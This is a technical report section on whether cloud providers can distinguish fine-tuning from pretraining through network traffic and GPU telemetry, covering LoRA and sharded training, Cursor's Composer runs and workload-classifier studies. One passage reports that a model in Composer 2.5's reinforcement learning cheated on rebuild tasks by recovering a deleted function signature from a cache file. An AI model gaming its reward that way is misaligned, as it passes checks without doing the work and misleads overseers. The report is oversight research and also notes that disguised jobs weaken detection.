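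### Sharded weights

The other common way to fit a large model is to shard it. Each accelerator permanently stores only a small part of the weights, gradients and optimizer data, but runs its own share of the batch through the whole model by temporarily copying the missing weights from other accelerators, one layer at a time. The best-known versions are ZeRO-3, from the DeepSpeed training library, and Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), from PyTorch.

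For each layer, the accelerators gather the full weights for the forward computation, discard them to free memory, gather them again for the backward computation, and then combine the new gradients. According to *ZeRO* (2019), the paper that introduced the method, the two gathers and the gradient combination each move about one model's worth of data across all layers. Ordinary all-reduce moves about two models' worth, so sharding raises the traffic by about half.

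LoRA removes only one of the three operations, because standard sharding software still gathers the frozen weights twice per step. Park and colleagues give the traffic as 3W for full training and 2W + Wₜ for LoRA, where W is the size of the model and Wₜ is the size of its trainable part. Since Wₜ is tiny, LoRA saves about a third of the traffic.

They also found that, on two servers with eight GPUs each, LoRA at rank 8 with ZeRO-3 moved 213.73 gigabytes between servers per step, split almost equally between the forward and backward passes. When they changed the software so that each server gathered the frozen weights once and kept them in its main memory, the traffic fell to 0.16 gigabytes per step. The customer's job was the same, so the software change alone cut traffic more than a thousandfold.

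The table applies these formulas to the 70-billion-parameter model on 128 accelerators in 16 servers, with 2 million tokens per step. It shows how many gigabytes each server exchanges with the other servers per step.

| How the job divides the model | Full training | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight replicas, each split over two servers: gradients | 123 | 0.11 |
| Eight replicas, each split over two servers: activations | 33 | 33 |
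| Sharded over all 128 accelerators | 394 | 263 |
| Sharded, with weights cached in each server | 263 | 0.25 |

Without caching, LoRA on a sharded model moves 263 gigabytes per server, more than the 155 gigabytes that full training moves when the developer splits the model instead of sharding it. Full training on a sharded model also moves 263 gigabytes if the weights are cached, because caching removes one of the two gathers. A provider that recorded only total traffic could not distinguish these two sharded jobs.

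Sharding is common in LoRA jobs that use several GPUs. *ALTO* (Zuo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls FSDP the de facto standard for these jobs, and *LoRAFusion* (2025) explains that LoRA systems mostly reuse methods developed for pretraining. Both papers propose or study faster alternatives, so they may overemphasize the weaknesses of current practice, but Park and colleagues' measurements support the point about traffic.

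Developers shard pretraining jobs too, so a sharded traffic pattern isn't a sign of fine-tuning. Lablup reports that Solar Open's engineers began with FSDP and lost 22% of their training speed when they scaled from 16 to 60 servers. They recovered it with a hybrid version that shards the model within smaller groups of accelerators and treats each group as a replica. This layout brings the traffic between groups closer to the simple all-reduce formula.

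LoRA's traffic may also change as its software improves. Zuo and colleagues shard the frozen model across several GPUs but give each GPU a different set of LoRA matrices to train, for example to compare settings. Each set stays on one GPU, so its gradients don't have to move between GPUs, though the frozen weights still do.

### Jobs that fit in one server

When a whole job runs inside one server, its accelerators exchange gradients, activations and weights over the server's internal links. The data-center network carries only supporting traffic, such as the dataset, checkpoints and logs.

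Many LoRA jobs are small enough for this. In the June 2026 round of MLPerf Training, an industry speed benchmark, groups of eight accelerators took between 5.6 and 28.6 minutes to complete the LoRA test on Llama 2 70B, depending on the chip, according to results published by Wccftech. Four of NVIDIA's GB300 chips took 19.3 minutes. But a customer can also run the same job on many more chips. NVIDIA (2026) ran it on 512 GPUs in 0.4 minutes, while the company's largest pretraining tests used 8,192 GPUs.

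A network measurement could miss most of the jobs in Shanghai AI Laboratory's Acme clusters. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that most jobs there requested a single GPU, and fewer than 7% requested more than the eight GPUs in one server. The small jobs include evaluations as well as training. In Kalos, the newer of the two clusters, they use little of the GPU time, so missing them matters less for finding large training runs than for classifying ordinary customers.

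Low network traffic therefore doesn't show that a job is using LoRA. Pretraining a small model on eight GPUs produces just as little, and so does full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, which needs about 112 gigabytes for its weights, gradients and optimizer data.

Fast GPU links now also extend beyond a single server. NVIDIA's NVL72 systems connect 72 GPUs in a rack by NVLink. The GPUs' combined memory is large enough for full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model with several replicas, and none of the gradient traffic would need to enter the wider data-center network.

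A provider could look at the traffic inside the machines instead. Avesani and colleagues note that NVLink is hard to inspect in detail without special hardware, whereas a provider can often capture Ethernet traffic with standard tools. NVIDIA's monitoring software can report the total bytes sent over NVLink, but that total includes both gradients and the much larger volume of activations.

### Batch size and gradient accumulation

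Gradient traffic per step depends on the number of trainable parameters. The traffic a provider sees per minute, or per token of training text, also depends on how often the job updates its weights. *ZeRO* states that when a job trains full copies of a model, the volume is inversely proportional to the batch size. If a step covers twice as many tokens, the job exchanges gradients half as often for the same amount of text.

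Gradient accumulation allows a batch to be too large to fit in the accelerators' memory at once. Each replica processes several smaller batches in turn, adds up their gradients locally and exchanges only the sum. In an example from Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs each hold a small model with 256 megabytes of gradients, and the target is 524,288 tokens per update. Each GPU processes two batches of 32 texts, with 1,024 tokens per text, and then joins one all-reduce.

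Hugging Face, the company behind a popular set of training libraries, warns in its guide *Gradient Synchronization* that PyTorch doesn't automatically detect when a developer is accumulating gradients. Unless the code turns synchronization off for the intermediate batches, the replicas exchange gradients after each one. A job that accumulates over eight batches would then send eight times as much gradient data as necessary, with the same model, data and number of updates.

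LoRA also tends to use small batches, which offsets some of its savings in gradient traffic. Zuo and colleagues trained LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three datasets and got the best results with 16 or fewer examples per batch, while quality fell above 32. Small batches also worked best when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model to favour the better of two answers.

The next table shows only gradient traffic, for the same 128 accelerators arranged as eight replicas of 16. It assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per accelerator, and 6 FLOP per parameter per token for full training or 4 for LoRA. The last row assumes 16 examples of 1,024 tokens.

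| Job | Tokens per step | Time per step | Sent per accelerator per step | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 2 million | 16 seconds | 15.3 GB | 930 MB per second |
| Full training | 250,000 | 2 seconds | 15.3 GB | 7,500 MB per second |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 2 million | 11 seconds | 14 MB | 1.3 MB per second |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16,384 | 0.09 seconds | 14 MB | 160 MB per second |

With equal batches, full training sends about 700 times as much gradient data per second as LoRA. If LoRA uses 16,384 tokens per step and full training uses 2 million, the ratio falls to about six. Zuo and colleagues found that small LoRA batches leave much of a GPU idle, which slows the steps and lowers LoRA's average rate, so the gap would be wider in practice.

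The average traffic rate in full training doesn't depend on the model's size, because doubling the number of weights doubles both the gradient data per step and the time each step takes. To estimate how many weights a job is training, a provider has to measure the traffic per step.

Accumulation reduces traffic much less with sharded models, because every pass through the model has to gather the weights again. If a job makes four passes before each update and combines its gradients only at the end, full training moves 9W per step and LoRA moves a little over 8W, so the saving from LoRA shrinks from a third to about a ninth. In a split model, full training and LoRA also send the same amount of activation traffic per token at any batch size.

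Zuo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a sharded LoRA job has fewer examples in its batch than it has GPUs. Some GPUs then receive no text to process, but they still take part in gathering the weights.

### What a provider can infer

To use the formula in reverse, a provider first has to identify individual training steps, and training traffic is regular enough to make this possible. Li and colleagues recorded the data sent by one GPU during the training of a 145-billion-parameter model and found repeated bursts separated by computation. Activations travel throughout each step, while the main exchange of gradients comes at the end.

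Measurements have to be frequent enough to separate gradients from activations. On a 400-gigabit-per-second link, sending 15.3 gigabytes takes about 0.3 seconds, and sending LoRA's 14 megabytes takes about 0.3 milliseconds. Acme's monitoring system took readings every 15 seconds. At that interval, a cumulative counter would still record all the bytes, but each reading would combine gradients with activations, and often one step with the next.

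The provider also needs to know how the customer has divided the accelerators into replicas. If each of 128 accelerators sends 15.3 gigabytes of gradients per step, the job has 33 billion trainable parameters with eight accelerators per replica, 70 billion with 16, and 163 billion with 32. Traffic between individual pairs of accelerators could reveal the layout, because each layout produces its own pattern. Li and colleagues trained a 39-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs in two layouts, and the maps of which GPUs exchanged data looked clearly different.

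Other choices can make the estimate wrong. A developer may compress gradients before sending them or use a different number format. If several replicas share a server, much of the ring's traffic stays inside it, so the network carries only part of what the accelerators send.

Once the provider has estimated the number of trainable parameters, it can use the time between gradient exchanges to estimate how many tokens the job processes per step. For full training, this is roughly the accelerators' combined useful speed in FLOP per second, multiplied by the step time and divided by 6 times the number of parameters. In the example, a 16-second step on 128 accelerators processes about 2 million tokens. Multiplying the tokens per step by the number of steps gives the total.

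This calculation needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, because their gradient traffic depends on all the weights but their arithmetic depends only on the active ones. For Solar Open, a provider that applied the 6 FLOP rule to all the parameters would underestimate the tokens per step by a factor of more than eight. These models also send tokens between accelerators that hold different sub-networks, and this traffic varies with the text. Li and colleagues could predict the time this traffic took to within 8% to 10%.

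The same calculation can reveal LoRA. If a provider assumed that the 14 megabytes per accelerator in the table came from full training of a small model, it would conclude that the model had 65 million parameters. At 11 seconds per step, the job would have to process about 1.4 billion tokens per step, hundreds of times the 2 million in the example. More plausibly, the accelerators are computing with a much larger model and updating only a small part of it. The evidence is weaker with LoRA's small batches, because the calculation then gives about 12 million tokens per step, which is high for so small a model but not absurd.

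Finding LoRA in this way also gives some evidence that the job started from an existing model. A LoRA job almost certainly did, because developers have little reason to freeze nearly all of a model's weights unless earlier training has already made them useful.

When a job updates every weight, its gradient traffic doesn't show whether it is fine-tuning or pretraining. On this layout, a 70-billion-parameter model produces 15.3 gigabytes of gradient traffic per accelerator per step whether it started from random weights or from a finished model. If the batch size and text length are also the same, the steps come at the same pace. Continued pretraining can keep up this pattern for days or weeks, just as pretraining does.

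## What do the largest fine-tuning runs look like?

Two of the largest documented training runs that start from an existing model produced Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, which the code-editor company Cursor released in March and May 2026. Both runs started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and combined continued pretraining with reinforcement-learning post-training. Cursor says its own training accounted for about three quarters of the total compute for Composer 2 and 85% for Composer 2.5. If those figures are right, Cursor used several times as much compute as it took to train the base model.

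### The base model and the continued pretraining

Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters with 32 billion active per token, after comparing it with two other open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. DeepSeek V3.2 was the best of the three at predicting Cursor's private code and at keeping track of long series of file edits. But Kimi K2.5 answered 83% of the questions in a test of coding knowledge, against 69% for DeepSeek V3.2, and it ran efficiently on Cursor's infrastructure. Cursor ignored benchmarks of coding agents at this stage because reinforcement learning can drastically change how well a model does on them.

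The continued pretraining ran on NVIDIA B300 GPUs. Cursor spent most of the compute on texts of 32,000 tokens, then moved to 256,000 tokens for a shorter phase. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, describes the amount of training on code as almost pretraining scale. Cursor also added layers that help the finished model produce text faster, and trained these from random weights, so not all of the run's starting weights were pretrained.

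Cursor tested whether continued pretraining improves later reinforcement learning, using a much smaller open model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. It trained three versions, with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same short supervised fine-tuning and an identical reinforcement-learning run. Versions that predicted Cursor's code better after the first two stages earned higher rewards after a fixed number of reinforcement-learning steps. Because the experiment covered only three versions of one small model, it is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The result still gives developers a reason to run a long stretch of continued pretraining before reinforcement learning, in which case a provider would see the two stages back to back.

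### A reinforcement-learning run, step by step

A rollout is one attempt by the model at a task. In Cursor's case, it is a whole working session in which the model reads files, edits them and runs commands. Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that a session might have 50 turns and last five to ten minutes or longer, and that the model might attempt each task, for example, 16 or 128 times.

After scoring the attempts, the system compares each one with the others in its group. In its simplest form, the calculation is

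update direction = sum over the group of (reward − average reward) × gradient of the attempt's log-probability

The log-probability measures how likely the model was to write that attempt. The update makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. Some versions of the method also divide by the spread of rewards in the group, but Cursor left this out because it greatly magnifies trivial differences between attempts that are all correct.

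Cursor divided the work among four services. Trainers compute the updates, and rollout workers generate the model's side of each session. A third service runs the environments, which are virtual machines where the model's commands run, and a fourth evaluates the model during training. The environments need a great many processors, mostly ordinary ones rather than accelerators. Cursor's platform managed hundreds of thousands of environments per cluster and could start more than 500 a second.

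In the simplest arrangement, the trainers wait for the rollout workers to finish their attempts, and the workers then wait for the updated weights. Dzhulgakov estimates that this leaves half the capacity idle. Cursor's version is asynchronous, so both groups work all the time. The trainers take finished attempts as they arrive, and the workers load new weights as soon as those are ready, even halfway through an attempt. As a result, some of the text comes from slightly older weights than the ones the trainers are updating, which can make training unstable if the gap grows.

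### Where the parts ran

The trainers have to work in step over a fast network, so Cursor kept them in one cluster. The rollout workers don't need such a network. Cassano said that Cursor used four clusters in total, far apart from each other, because very large single clusters are hard to find. Cursor also borrowed GPUs that were serving its previous model, Composer 1.5, at times when few people were using that model. Fireworks AI, which ran the rollouts, says there were three to four clusters and confirms that training and production traffic shared the same pool of GPUs.

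Estimates differ on how many accelerators the rollouts need. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, because generation has no backward pass. Cassano argues that a well-optimized system therefore needs only a third as many GPUs for generation as for training, or a quarter of the total. Dzhulgakov says the conventional split is a third of the cluster for training and two thirds for generation.

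Both can be right about different systems. If generation does a third as much arithmetic as training on twice as many GPUs, each generation GPU does a sixth as much useful arithmetic as a training GPU. That is plausible, because a model generates text one token at a time and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Cassano and Dzhulgakov did not give the split for Composer 2. Fireworks sells fast inference, so it has an interest in the claim that good software closes the gap.

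### Sending new weights to the workers

Every update leaves the rollout workers with outdated weights. At one byte per parameter, a full copy of Kimi K2.5 is about 1.04 terabytes. Dzhulgakov puts a training step at five to fifteen minutes. A 10-gigabit-per-second link between clusters would need about 14 minutes to move a full copy, so the workers would always be about a step behind.

Cursor avoids this by sending only the differences. Each trainer keeps its previous upload, compares it with the new weights and uploads the changes to shared cloud storage. Each rollout cluster then downloads the changes and rebuilds the full model.

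This works because a reinforcement-learning step changes each weight very little. In the common 16-bit format bf16, neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a much smaller change usually disappears in rounding. The trainers keep a more precise copy in which the small changes add up over many steps. *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026), which describes a training system for GPUs on ordinary network links, found that only about 1% of values changed per step. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* cites a Fireworks figure of more than 98% unchanged for a trillion-parameter model.

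Estimates of the size of one transfer for a model like Kimi K2.5 differ by about a factor of ten:

| Basis | Size of one transfer | Share of a full copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's technical report, "a handful of gigabytes" | About 5 GB | 0.5% |
| 1% of weights changed, one byte each, positions not counted | 10 GB | 1% |
| Fireworks AI's sample setup | 22 GB | 2% |
| Dzhulgakov, about 20 times smaller than the model | 50 GB | 5% |

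The Fireworks row comes from Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, which doesn't identify the sample setup as Cursor's run. Dzhulgakov was speaking loosely, and Cursor had direct access to its own numbers, so the lower figures are probably more accurate for Composer 2. Fireworks also sends an occasional full copy as a fresh starting point, so its total saving over 50 steps was about 94% rather than 98%. The difference corresponds to about two full copies.

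Even 20 gigabytes every ten minutes averages only 33 megabytes per second for the whole job. In the earlier example of full training on a 70-billion-parameter model, each accelerator sent 930 megabytes of gradients per second. A provider looking at total traffic would hardly notice the weight transfers, but their timing is distinctive. A pretraining job also saves checkpoints, but it has little reason to send a small file every few minutes to distant clusters that generate text. This pattern would not appear on the links between sites if a customer ran the whole job in one cluster.

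### How much of the compute was Cursor's

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a statement by Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) has Robinson saying that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base, which is a different claim, since it leaves out the reinforcement learning. eWeek's version fits better with what Cursor later published about Composer 2.5. A chart in Cursor's *Composer*, the model's product page, divides the compute between Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's own work, and gives 85% to "additional training and RL".

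Cursor has not published the number of accelerators or the length of either run, but the shares allow a rough estimate of compute. Moonshot reported pretraining Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and training Kimi K2.5 on roughly 15 trillion more. With 32 billion active parameters, the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token gives about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the base. Cursor's part would then be about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Composer 2 and 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Composer 2.5. For comparison, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

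At the speed that Upstage reached on its B200s, 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 18 million accelerator-hours, or 37 days on 20,000 accelerators. Cassano said that Cursor has tens of thousands of GPUs, so the estimate is feasible. It could still be well off, because Cursor doesn't specify whether it counted operations or GPU time, or whether it included rollouts and test runs. But even a fifth of the estimate for Composer 2.5 would be six times the compute of Olmo 3's pretraining.

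The second run differed from the first mainly in its training methods and data. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type, the model deletes a feature from a working program, and the task is then to rebuild it until the original tests pass. As the model improved, it found ways to cheat, in one case by recovering a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file.

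### What the training achieved

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figures | – | 73.0% | 50.8% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% on a harder version | 79.8% | 69.3% |

All three benchmarks test programming. Composer 2's gain over its base is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions and which resembles the training tasks most closely. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain almost disappears if the comparison uses Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5 instead of Cursor's. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is clear with either figure. Composer 2.5 improves on Composer 2 by more than the CursorBench column shows, because Composer 2 scored only 52.2% on the harder version of CursorBench. In Cursor's comparison, Composer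 2.5 was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on both public benchmarks. It was 13 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench and two points ahead on SWE-bench Multilingual.

### How the base model became known

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 as its own model, without mentioning Kimi. eWeek reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. According to Çelebi's *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5*, the clue was a model identifier in a post on X. The Decoder instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery.

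Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation, in a statement that the software developer and blogger Simon Willison reproduces and dates to 20 March (Willison, 2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". The technical report, published after the launch, names the base model and explains the choice. Outsiders therefore learned the starting point from a piece of text and from the companies involved, not from hardware measurements.

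### Other documented runs

Other developers have published clearer figures for smaller runs. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported in June 2025 that the reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs and cost about $535,000 in rental fees. Prime Intellect, a US company, built INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, from the open model GLM-4.5-Air. The work took about two months on 512 H200 GPUs, including supervised fine-tuning and trial runs.

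| Run | Parameters (active) | Accelerators | Time | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1, reinforcement learning | 456 billion (46 billion) | 512 H800 | 3 weeks | 258,000 |
| INTELLECT-3, all post-training | 106 billion (12 billion) | 512 H200 | About 2 months | At most 740,000 |
| Composer 2.5, all of Cursor's training | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | Not published | Not published | About 18 million (estimated) |

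The first two runs used about as many GPUs as Upstage's pretraining of Solar Open, which ran on 480 B200s. DeepSeek also used 512 H800s for the reinforcement learning of its R1 model. Cluster size would not distinguish any of these fine-tuning jobs from a modest pretraining run.

Before MiniMax-M1's three weeks of reinforcement learning, MiniMax continued pretraining an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, on 7.5 trillion tokens. This took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the compute of Olmo 3's pretraining. The reinforcement learning could have used at most 9 × 10²³ FLOP, if every GPU had run at peak speed throughout, and it certainly used much less. A provider that saw only the reinforcement learning would have missed most of the compute that went into adapting the model.

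The models that developers adapt are also getting larger. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes a post-trained version of the 3-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 that came out in October, three months after the original. At one byte per weight, a full copy of the model would take 3 terabytes.

Cursor is moving towards pretraining. Cursor and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, announced a larger model trained from scratch with ten times the total compute. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). A provider therefore can't assume that a customer known for fine-tuning will only fine-tune.

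### Why such a run is hard to read from outside

Compute is harder to estimate from rented chip hours for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, made such estimates to work out what several companies spent on training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning reach 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, and that reinforcement learning reaches 5% to 20%. They attribute the lower range to reinforcement learning's large share of inference, which uses the chips less fully. However, their appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning.

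The next table shows what the assumptions imply for a total of one million H800-hours. The H800's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

| Assumed kind of job | Share of peak speed | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining or supervised fine-tuning | 15–35% | 5.3 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning, main text | 5–20% | 1.8 × 10²³ to 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning, appendix | 1–10% | 3.6 × 10²² to 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

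These are assumptions, not measurements. The pretraining range is consistent with Olmo 3, which ran at about 30% of peak including stoppages. Less evidence is available to check the reinforcement-learning ranges, and Cassano's argument implies that a well-run system should do better. If training GPUs run at 30% of peak and generating GPUs at a sixth of that, the conventional split gives an average of about 13% over the whole job, near the middle of the range in the main text.

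Low-precision arithmetic complicates the conversion further. Cursor ran the experts' part of the forward pass in a 4-bit format and the backward pass in 8-bit. Chips do these operations faster than 16-bit ones, so a provider that compares the work with the chips' peak 16-bit speed will misjudge how busy they are.

Each company that hosts part of the job also sees a different kind of activity:

| Part of Composer 2's run | Location | What the host could measure |
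|---|---|---|
| Trainers | One cluster | Forward and backward passes, gradient traffic for every weight, an update every 5 to 15 minutes |
| Rollout workers | Clusters in the US and Europe | Text generation with no backward pass, and new weights arriving after each update |
| Environments | Ordinary processors in four regions | Very large numbers of virtual machines running code |

The trainers' host has the best chance of recognizing the job. Here the weights change a few times an hour, compared with every few seconds in the earlier pretraining example. Cursor also split each text across two accelerators during continued pretraining and eight during reinforcement learning, so which accelerators exchange data would have changed between the stages.

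Cursor used the Muon optimizer for Composer 2.5's continued pretraining. Muon needs whole weight matrices, so the accelerators exchange pieces of them before and after each calculation. This makes the traffic harder to interpret, because the formula for gradient traffic doesn't include the exchange. Scheduler logs would also be less informative than for Solar Open, whose run broke into hundreds of sessions, because Cursor's software replaced faulty machines with standby ones and carried on.

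The host of the rollout workers sees something close to an ordinary chatbot service, except that the weights change often. Even that difference is less clear at Cursor, which also trains on real users' sessions, with their reactions as the reward, and releases improved versions of the model several times a day. In that form of training the rollouts are the commercial service, so no measurement of the hardware could separate the two.

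Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted platform, and The Decoder reported that the commercial licence ran through Fireworks too. Fireworks therefore also knew the starting weights from its business records, which a company that only rented Cursor the training machines would not have had.

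## What have experiments in classifying workloads shown?

A provider has to establish that a job is training before it can rely on estimates based on job size and gradient traffic. Since 2022, several research teams have tested whether hardware measurements alone are enough to identify the kind of work a GPU is doing. The best classifiers now separate training from other work, such as inference, with 97% to 98% accuracy. But the teams counted fine-tuning, including LoRA, as training, so their results don't show that a provider can tell fine-tuning from pretraining.

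### An early test on a university cluster

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* and invited others to classify them more accurately than they had. They knew what each job was because they had run the jobs themselves, using well-known neural networks. The 26 labels were network designs, including nine versions of the image model U-Net and two small language models, BERT and DistilBERT. Each recording covered about 60 seconds of seven GPU readings, such as utilization, memory use, temperature and power.

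The best classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. Its input was 28 numbers per recording, which summarized how much each reading varied and how the readings varied together. It classified the design correctly for 93.02% of recordings from the middle of a job, but for 81.80% of those from the start. The team suggests that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading and preparing data.

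The 93% may be too high. A job on several GPUs produced several recordings with the same label, and the team used 80% of the recordings for fitting and 20% for testing. If recordings of one job were in both sets, the classifier could have scored well by recognizing that job.

All the labelled jobs were training jobs, so the challenge did not test whether training can be distinguished from inference. It showed that ordinary sensors can distinguish training jobs whose arithmetic differs. Fine-tuning and pretraining of the same model use the same arithmetic in each step, so the result doesn't apply to them.

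### Training against everything else

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, made 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. They read nine signals once a second from NVIDIA's standard management software: GPU and memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent to and from the host computer. Collecting these doesn't measurably slow the job. They contrast this with another team's method, whose profiling tool makes programs 13 to 54 times slower.

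They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and computed 166 statistics for each, such as average power and how regularly the power rose and fell. A random forest separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It flagged 98.90% of the training windows (its recall) and mistakenly flagged 3.06% of the other windows (its false-positive rate). Five-second windows did almost as well, at 98.15%.

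The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware, with at least 99.4% accuracy when Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth. But classifiers fitted to a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-center GPUs, so a provider would need examples from varied hardware. Accuracy averaged 97.6% when the researchers held out one ordinary workload at a time, a better guide to jobs that a provider has never seen.

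Gargiulo and Kulp measured the electric current instead of relying on the machine's own software. They put a Rogowski coil, a sensor that picks up the magnetic field around a cable, on the power supply of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings per second and fitted a classifier to sort them into training, inference and non-AI computation. It was 97% accurate on language models left out of the fitting. The macro-averaged F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms and weights the three classes equally, was 0.955. Accuracy was still 94.6% at about 38,000 readings per second.

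In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current with the same kind of coil. Kimpson fitted a model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. The model flagged at least 99.9% of training windows and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This method needs no examples of forbidden work, but it can only detect forbidden work if the current differs from that of permitted work. The experiment did not test whether the current differs between fine-tuning and pretraining, so it does not show that the method would catch a customer who declared fine-tuning but was pretraining.

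Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested a way to check a GPU when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. An overseer sends computational puzzles to the GPU and times the answers, which arrive late if the GPU is busy with something else. In one version, the overseer fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data and later sends a puzzle that requires the data. If the data has moved to the host's memory, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. A 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the data into the host's memory, so the test can reveal that a very large model is on the chip.

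Rahman and Tajdari cite the work of Monfared and colleagues as a study of how to detect training. However, Monfared and colleagues ran their probes alongside language-model inference, included no training jobs, and left the calculation of error rates to later work.

### Why training stands out

Unlike inference, training has a backward pass and an optimizer update. Because the backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, Rahman and Tajdari infer that training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, and that a developer can't avoid this without giving up the weight updates. But a provider can't check the ratio directly because it doesn't know how many tokens a customer's job has processed.

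Wang and colleagues found that power draw rises with the workload only until the chip approaches its limit, after which more work mainly takes longer. Classifiers therefore depend heavily on how the readings change over time. In the version that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for practical use, the step that separates training from inference uses only the shape and rhythm of the signals, not absolute levels of power and memory.

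They also tested a simpler measure, arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves from memory. Of the 286 configurations of non-training work they ran on an H100, 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training, so a rule based on this ratio alone would flag much ordinary inference.

In Wang and colleagues' recordings of fine-tuning, each forward pass appears as a short interval of high power, followed by a longer and more variable backward pass. When the job saves a checkpoint, computation largely stops and power drops to a low plateau. In their recordings of inference, the chip processes the user's prompt in a short burst of high power, then generates the answer at lower power. A server with steady traffic repeats this cycle without the deep drops that checkpoints cause.

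According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the optimizer update is the most recognizable part of training. It does little arithmetic on a large amount of data, so the cores spend much of their time waiting for memory. The current dips, and most of its remaining variation is at low frequencies. The three phases of training differ most clearly in current variations below 200 cycles per second, which explains why slower sampling reduced accuracy so little.

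By design, every training recording in the experiment contained at least one complete update. Real jobs often update less frequently. In the earlier example of full training on a 70-billion-parameter model, a step took 16 seconds, so a five-second recording would include the update less than a third of the time. Cursor's reinforcement-learning trainers updated the weights only every 5 to 15 minutes. A provider monitoring such jobs would need much longer recordings, or would have to recognize training by the backward pass alone.

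### What the training class contains

The table lists the jobs used to obtain the two main accuracy figures and the jobs in Wang and colleagues' dataset, which contains recordings but no classifier.

| Study | Jobs in the training class | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 180 ordinary supervised runs, 72 with data-parallel replicas, 152 with sharded weights, 42 undisguised LoRA, 421 disguised (some of them LoRA) | 352 inference, 185 other |
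| Gargiulo and Kulp | 170 full fine-tuning, 170 LoRA, 170 with gradient accumulation | 170 inference, 250 non-AI |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,788 fine-tuning runs (full, LoRA and QLoRA) | 405 inference |

Detection is weaker when an operator deliberately disguises a job. Even for undisguised jobs, none of these studies has a separate class for pretraining. Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings all come from finished models, and Wang and colleagues' runs all start from pretrained ones. Rahman and Tajdari give the same label to fine-tuning BERT and training an image classifier, both of which are supervised runs. A classifier could therefore give every pretraining and fine-tuning job the same label and still be scored as correct.

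*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison because it treats fine-tuning as a separate signal in a data center's total power draw. It models fine-tuning with the same equations as other training but changes the parameters so that the cycle repeats more slowly, the tail phase lasts longer, and the power drops further towards idle.

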